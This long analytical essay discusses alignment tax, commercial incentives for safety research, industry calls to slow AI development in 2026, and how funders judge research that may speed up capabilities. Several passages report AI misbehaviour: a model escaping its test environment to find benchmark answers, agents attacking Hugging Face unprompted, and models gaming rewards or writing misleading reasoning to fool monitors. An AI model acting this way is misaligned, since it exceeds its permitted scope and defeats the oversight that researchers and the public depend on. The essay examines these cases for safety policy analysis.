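Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker in practice than one might expect, because advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking. If the rival learns the new method and the developer now needs 13 steps to stay ahead, the developer can again give up only one step. Both companies are then also developing AI faster than before.

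A safety method with a negative alignment tax, meaning one that makes models more capable, might also give a careful developer more room to spend on safety, but mainly if its rivals don't have the method. AE Studio wants every company to adopt such methods, which would remove the careful developer's advantage.

### Safety research that companies have reasons to do

If companies adopt safety methods that benefit them, they should also be willing to develop some of those methods themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It considers whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its AI more useful.

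| Topic | Papers | A commercial reason for or against the work |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | May suggest better designs and attract skilled staff |
| Robustness in unusual conditions | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May limit what AI agents can do |
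| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | Unlikely to help current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety rules |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | May cause bad publicity or legal liability |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | Unclear blame weakens the incentive |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | May let companies deploy misaligned models |

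The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue all four. Among human feedback methods, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour those that bring quick benefits, such as RLHF, over speculative ones such as debate. They expected companies to keep neglecting models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and new designs that are safer from the start.

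Commercial value doesn't fully explain which safety research companies publish. Honest AI would be extremely valuable to them, yet they published only three papers on it. They may keep some of this research secret because it also improves their products, so counting papers can understate how much they do. Delaney and colleagues' search also missed some relevant DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems. Interpretability has a less direct commercial benefit but is the second-largest topic. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might be due to its values and history.

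Anthropic's later success with business customers supports the idea that some safety work pays. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many of the company's precautions against catastrophic risks had also made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it win large corporate customers.

Delaney and colleagues warn that outside funders may waste money by duplicating what companies will do anyway. Suppose a project to make models follow instructions more reliably would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but there is a 90% chance that companies would do the same work without a grant. The grant then lowers the risk by only 0.1 points on average. A project on interactions between AI systems might lower the risk by 0.4 points, but if there is a 25% chance that companies would do it anyway, a grant for it lowers the risk by 0.3 points.

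Outside support for profitable safety research may therefore do little good or harm, because companies would also have caused most of any speed-up without it. This is a problem for AE Studio's strategy, since the more certain companies are to adopt a method because it is profitable, the more likely they are to develop it themselves. Outside funding can make more difference to methods that would be profitable if they worked but are too speculative for a company to pursue, which fits AE Studio's interest in neglected approaches.

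Funders can also be useful in areas where companies are already active. Companies have a reason to design safety evaluations that their own models will pass, so Delaney and colleagues recommend independent work on evaluations no matter how much the companies do themselves. Outside researchers may publish a method that a leading company would have kept secret. Other companies can then use it, though they may drop the part that improves safety and keep only what is useful to them.

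### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot accepted a small loss of performance for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

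Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Delaney and colleagues had expected removing dangerous training data to be a fairly weak safety method, because a model may infer the missing information from other text. Another likely reason for its weakness is that Moonshot built the new model by training K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Leaving material out of this extra training could limit what the new model learned, but probably didn't remove what K3 already knew.

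Most customers probably lost little. Most people who use a coding model don't need it to break into computers, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

But Moonshot still needed a reason to make even a small sacrifice, and outside pressure is a likely one. British and American government testers had found that K3 helped with cyberattacks and that its safeguards did not prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. K3 drew further scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

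Moonshot may also have been genuinely concerned, since nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded its weights. Whichever motive mattered more, the decision was easier because Moonshot had to give up little.

The benefit to the public may be small as well. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so an attacker could use that model instead. Moonshot's restraint would protect the public more if other developers of open models did the same.

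### The calls to slow down

Slowing down AI development sets a company back far more than removing some training data does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They warned that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

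These employees may have had some of the bargaining power that Redwood Research describes. But a company that slowed down to satisfy its staff would still fall behind its rivals, so it made sense for the employees to ask the government for help.

Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

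Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment research, before AI reached critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. He had not favoured a pause in 2023, because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous systems. His position resembles Christiano's view that safety researchers learn most from systems that are close to dangerous.

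Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace and put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described disagreement in the industry about a coordinated slowdown.

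Amodei's plan shows which measures a company is willing to take alone. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, but said this needed industry-wide coordination and some help from government. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones as well. He argued that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

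Company leaders had a reason to slow down because they lacked adequate safety methods, and pressure probably affected when they spoke. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But what Anthropic would promise on its own seems to have depended on how much it would lose, since admitting evaluators would set it back much less than falling behind. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival.

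A lower alignment tax wouldn't stop companies from losing ground to competitors when they slow down. It could reduce how much ground they lose, however, if faster safety progress meant they didn't have to slow down as much or for as long.

### Models that staff think are too unsafe to release

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the unreleased models safely, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

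Reinforcement learning is part of the problem, because it has made models more capable but also better at gaming their rewards. A model may get round a safety measure if doing so raises its score. Researchers used to look for such behaviour in the model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

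Researchers have not found a technical way to control these models. Some insiders think they will find one, while others want companies to stop training new models. The two companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Nobody knows how to build an aligned version of these models, so a high alignment tax isn't what makes these releases unsafe. The situation is closer to what LessWrong calls Max Tax, where the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Spending more money or accepting worse performance wouldn't make the models safe to release, though it might support the research that eventually does.

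Commercial pressure may still decide whether the companies release the models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. The delay suggests that a company will sometimes accept a cost without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although the delay's effect on Anthropic's business is unclear.

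### How cheaper safety speeds up deployment

When safety problems are holding up a release, a faster safety method also brings the release forward, as in the deployment-threshold argument. Suppose a company has trained a model but needs nine months to align it before release. If researchers find a method that takes three months, customers get the model six months sooner, and the company has six more months of income to spend on the next one.

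The method may still reduce risk, because companies use unreleased models themselves. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose an unaligned model adds 0.3 percentage points of risk for each month the company uses it internally, while an aligned model that is available to the public adds 0.1 points a month. This table shows the total risk over a year:

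| What the company does before aligning the model | Alignment takes 9 months | Alignment takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model internally | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Does not use the model | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

If the company uses the model while it works on alignment, the faster method lowers risk by 1.2 points. If it doesn't use the model, the faster method raises risk by 0.6 points, because the public is exposed to the remaining risk for nine months instead of three.

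These figures exclude the effect on the next model. If each month of lost preparation adds half a point of risk, bringing the next model forward by more than 2.4 months would outweigh the 1.2-point benefit. A company that aligned its model but used it only internally would avoid the speed-up that comes from selling it, though the model could still help the company's own researchers work faster.

Several kinds of safety research are commercially valuable because they allow companies to deploy AI more widely. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness can make AI suitable for high-stakes work, and that unlearning lets companies use a model in more situations by making it less risky. Control could even let a company deploy a misaligned model. Lower risk makes wider deployment possible, so a company can't easily reduce risk without being tempted to deploy more.

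The worst case is a method that seems to make a model safe but doesn't, because the company might then release a model it was right to hold back. A method that would clear a model for release therefore needs stronger evidence than one that improves a model already on sale, preferably from evaluators who don't profit from the release.

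## How researchers and funders judge research that may advance capabilities

Researchers and their funders choose which safety methods to develop long before companies choose which to use. In early 2024, AE Studio asked alignment researchers about work that might also make AI more capable, and most did not want to forbid it. In their published criteria, funders often address the issue indirectly, for instance by asking whether someone else would do the work anyway.

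### AE Studio's survey

AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers for a survey by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 80% had funding for their alignment work at the time, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research.

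Respondents rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then rated how far they thought the alignment community as a whole believed each one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports the results for two statements about capabilities:

- About 70% disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done".
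- About 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

Respondents expected the community to be considerably more hostile to capabilities research than they were themselves, although they were good at guessing which research directions their colleagues favoured. If they overestimated this hostility, some researchers may be avoiding useful projects for fear of disapproval that few colleagues would express.

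But AE Studio could compare these guesses only with the answers of people who took part. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey halfway, suspected that it had attracted junior and less involved people, and that others were put off because a little-known company was running it. AE Studio replied with its figures on funding and experience. Those figures are good evidence that respondents weren't beginners, but people more hostile to capabilities may still have stayed away. If so, the guesses about the whole community could be more accurate than the survey suggests.

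A more serious problem is that the statements are too extreme to reveal much about how researchers would judge a real project. Almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so banning all research that might do so would leave very little to work on. A researcher could reject the ban and still refuse to work on anything with a 20% chance of speeding up AI. Two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can pursue both, so a researcher who thinks the goals usually conflict should still disagree with the second statement. Even someone who follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's strict rule could reject both statements, because the rule forbids measurable gains in general capability, not every possible gain.

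The survey is therefore good evidence that few alignment researchers want a total ban, but weak evidence that they support AE Studio's search for methods with a negative alignment tax. About 30% of respondents were neutral or agreed with the first statement, which is perhaps more surprising given how extreme it is. Two respondents also told AE Studio that these questions were unclear.

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If 70% rejected the ban, at least 30% must have held both views. AE Studio attributes this to researchers thinking that capabilities are advancing so quickly that alignment work is unlikely to speed them up much. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons. Some respondents may instead want governments to slow everyone down but see little point in holding back alone.

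A better survey would give respondents a numerical trade-off. It might ask whether they would work on a method that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings dangerous AI forward by two months, and vary both figures. AE Studio itself called for a more precise follow-up, but no later survey appears to have asked alignment researchers about this.

Opinions may have changed since 2024, when most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, reported that many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. Researchers who now expect to have less time might worry more about losing a month of it, or they might be more willing to accept side effects for quick results.

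### What funders ask about

Coefficient Giving also increased its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who earlier worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

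Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

The announcement of these changes doesn't discuss whether grants might speed up AI. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, at the same time, and the project's published guidance doesn't discuss this either. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving may still consider the question when they investigate a proposal.

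Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* says the project seeks founders who will pursue social good that markets won't provide on their own. Companies already have an incentive to make AI more useful, so a strict reading of this criterion would count against many methods with a negative alignment tax. However, Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says some for-profit companies can apply if they show a charitable purpose. It also warns founders that revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about. Grants range from $200,000 for developing an idea to $200 million or more for a large organisation.

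Coefficient Giving's technical staff also consider how neglected a project is. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for people who want to train with those staff, lists assessing a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability among the tasks, along with interviewing outside experts. A grant makes more difference when a problem is neglected, because nobody else is likely to solve it soon.

In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, which offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to study models with public weights. One suggested project is to train a model in ways that improve defensive skills while improving offensive ones as little as possible. In cybersecurity, for example, detecting attacks may mostly help defenders, while evading detection mostly helps attackers.

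This is a differential test, but it is narrow because a researcher could pass it by comparing defence with attack, without measuring general capability. It is also one of several suggestions, not a condition for every grant.

In an earlier call, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) showed more concern about losses of capability than about gains. It set aside about $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), but did not ask applicants whether their work might advance capabilities.

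Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) deals with the issue in its detailed criteria without naming it. In the section on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy asked for research on models that competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid. It excluded cases where a model makes things up or misunderstands, because it expected developers to fix such failures as they made models more capable. *Safetywashing* raises the same concern about benchmarks. A funder who follows this criterion avoids paying for safety gains that ordinary progress would bring anyway.

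Open Philanthropy also wanted alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave), partly because adversarial training reduces general capability. It was therefore looking for a lower alignment tax, though not necessarily a negative one. It was willing to accept a much higher tax for models with a more transparent design, which did not have to compete with mainstream models, but it set a high bar for funding them.

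Open Philanthropy's call for work on AI governance listed "project risks" among its criteria, along with cost-effectiveness and the applicant's strategic judgement, according to a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. Speeding up AI could count as such a risk.

Funders may not be neutral judges of research that makes AI more profitable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. Chen was worried about what would happen to safety funding if AI companies lost most of their value. But such investments would also create a conflict of interest, because a donor who owns part of an AI company gains when safety research improves its products. None of this shows that the conflict has affected any grant.

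### Four tests applied to one proposal

A funder can judge research that might advance capabilities in at least four ways. They can forbid any gain in general capability, weigh the gain against the safety benefit, ask what would happen without the research, or pay for the research but restrict who sees the results.

Suppose a team seeks a grant for a cheaper way of training models to be honest. In a trial on a small model, the method cut the share of dishonest answers from 40% to 25% and raised the score on a general knowledge test from 60% to 63%. The funder estimates that the method would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but bring dangerous AI forward by three weeks. If a year of preparation lowers that chance by 2 points, as in the earlier break-even calculation, losing three weeks raises it by about 0.12 points.

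A funder who strictly forbids any capability gain would reject the proposal if the 3-point rise in accuracy is real. The rise could easily be due to chance on a test with 500 questions, but would be clear on one with 10,000. The rule is less objective than it looks unless the funder decides in advance how large the test must be. The team could try to remove whatever raises accuracy, but companies would then have less reason to adopt the method.

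The method removes 0.20 points of risk and adds 0.12, so a funder who weighs the two would support it. But this result depends heavily on the estimates. The funder should reject the proposal if the speed-up were longer than 5.2 weeks, or if a year of preparation were worth more than about 3.5 points.

**Asking what would happen anyway.** Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies would soon find the same accuracy gain on their own, because customers pay for accuracy, but only a 30% chance of their finding the honesty gain. This strengthens the case for the grant, which is then responsible for 70% of the safety benefit, or 0.14 points, and for 20% of the speed-up, which adds about 0.02 points.

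If the two gains come from a single technique, companies can't find one without the other. With a 90% chance that they would develop the technique anyway, the grant removes 0.02 points of risk and adds 0.01, so it does little good or harm.

This test is also easy to abuse. If ten teams could make the same discovery, each can honestly claim that it would happen without them, even though it would come much later if all ten held back. A funder who supports several of these teams should judge the grants together.

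**Restricting publication.** The funder could pay for the work on condition that the team shares it only with a few careful companies. Suppose this keeps half of the safety benefit and a third of the speed-up. The method then removes 0.10 points of risk and adds 0.04, for a net benefit of 0.06 points. Open publication is slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.08 points.

| Test | Risk removed | Risk added | Decision |
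|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any gain | Not considered | Not considered | Reject |
| Weigh the gain | 0.20 points | 0.12 points | Fund |
| Ask what would happen anyway (separate gains) | 0.14 points | 0.02 points | Fund |
| Restrict publication | 0.10 points | 0.04 points | Fund, but publishing is better |

Secrecy suits some kinds of research better than others. A method for making models more honest makes AI safer only if developers use it, and those developers would also benefit from the extra accuracy. A discovery about how models learn, however, might help a small group of safety researchers even if nobody else heard about it.

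The tests also work best at different stages. Before any work begins, a funder can estimate benefits and ask what companies would do. It usually learns how much a method raises capability only after the first experiments, and it can't decide sensibly about publication until then. For the honesty proposal, a small grant for a trial on a larger model would give the funder better estimates before it committed the rest of the money.

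### A dispute about a benchmark for safety research

Researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme had to defend one of their projects against the concern that it could advance capabilities. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark of how well AI models can choose between proposals for safety research, which the researchers hope will help to automate that research. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that it sounded almost the same as a benchmark for general research judgement, which Anthropic could use to train more capable models.

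One of the researchers replied that the benchmark covers safety research whose quality is hard to verify, while companies can more easily build tests for work with clear numerical results and will do so anyway. The researcher also argued that training a model to do well on one hard-to-verify task probably doesn't improve its judgement much on others, since models would otherwise be much stronger already. Because the benchmark is small, the researcher saw its main contribution as a better method for collecting experts' preferences, and expected this method to help safety more than capabilities.

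The researcher also admitted a risk that, if many such benchmarks become available, companies could use them to find training methods that improve judgement in general.

This defence depends both on whether the benefits outweigh the harm and on what would happen anyway. The team also restricted publication, giving the benchmark only to AI safety researchers who ask for it. But it published the method for collecting preferences, which it considered the more important contribution and which capabilities researchers can also use.

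The reply may be right, but it came from someone with a stake in the project, and none of its estimates is quantified. The benchmark's own results suggest that an independent judge would have struggled to do much better.

### How far experts agree about safety proposals

To build TASTE, the team recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 short research proposals, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. For each question, four researchers scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

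Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher and someone from the other pair preferred the same one of two proposals. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and discussion didn't help. Agreement was clearly better only when a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion, which was true in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. When such a researcher also scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart, agreement rose to 83%, but there were only 18 such comparisons.

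The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that meet both conditions, some written for different questions. The team estimates that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. It selected the clearest cases, so agreement would be much lower on an ordinary choice between proposals.

Low agreement doesn't have to mean that experts know nothing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

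$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If q is 62%, two experts agree 53% of the time. An expert can therefore be right noticeably more often than chance even though two experts agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. However, 53% is so close to 50% that the result is also consistent with pure guessing.

Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and sometimes judged topics outside their own field. A funder who investigates a proposal for weeks should make fewer of these mistakes.

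Other disagreements would be harder to remove. About 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A funder who weighs a safety benefit against a speed-up has to make both kinds of judgement and also predict what companies will do with the result. The instructions for TASTE didn't mention effects on capabilities, so its results don't show how much experts agree about those, though they probably agree even less.

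AI models can't yet make these judgements reliably. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. A reader pointed out that the comparison with people was uneven, because only the researchers could discuss the proposals.

### What low agreement means for funding decisions

If judgements about safety proposals are this unreliable, a small estimated advantage is a poor reason to fund risky research. The honesty method's estimated net benefit is 0.08 points. If the funder has overestimated the safety benefit by a factor of two, the method adds more risk (0.12 points) than it removes (0.10 points). A benefit of 1 point would still outweigh the added risk after the same mistake. This strengthens the case for using the strict rule by default when the expected benefit is modest.

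Asking more people also helps. If nine experts each have a 62% chance of picking the better of two proposals and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 77% of the time. The improvement is smaller if the experts share blind spots, as people from one research community often do. A funder could reduce this problem by including a capabilities researcher, who may know better than a safety researcher whether a method is new or commercially useful.

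Fast decisions by one or two people carry more risk when a project could speed up AI. At Manifund, for instance, individual grantmakers decide independently and grants can go out within days, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. This works well for ordinary projects, because a good proposal that one grantmaker wrongly rejects can find support from another. With a harmful proposal, the same arrangement works in reverse. If five funders consider it independently and each has a 20% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

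$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Funders could lower this risk by asking each other why they turned a proposal down, but they would need to ask before the team publishes.
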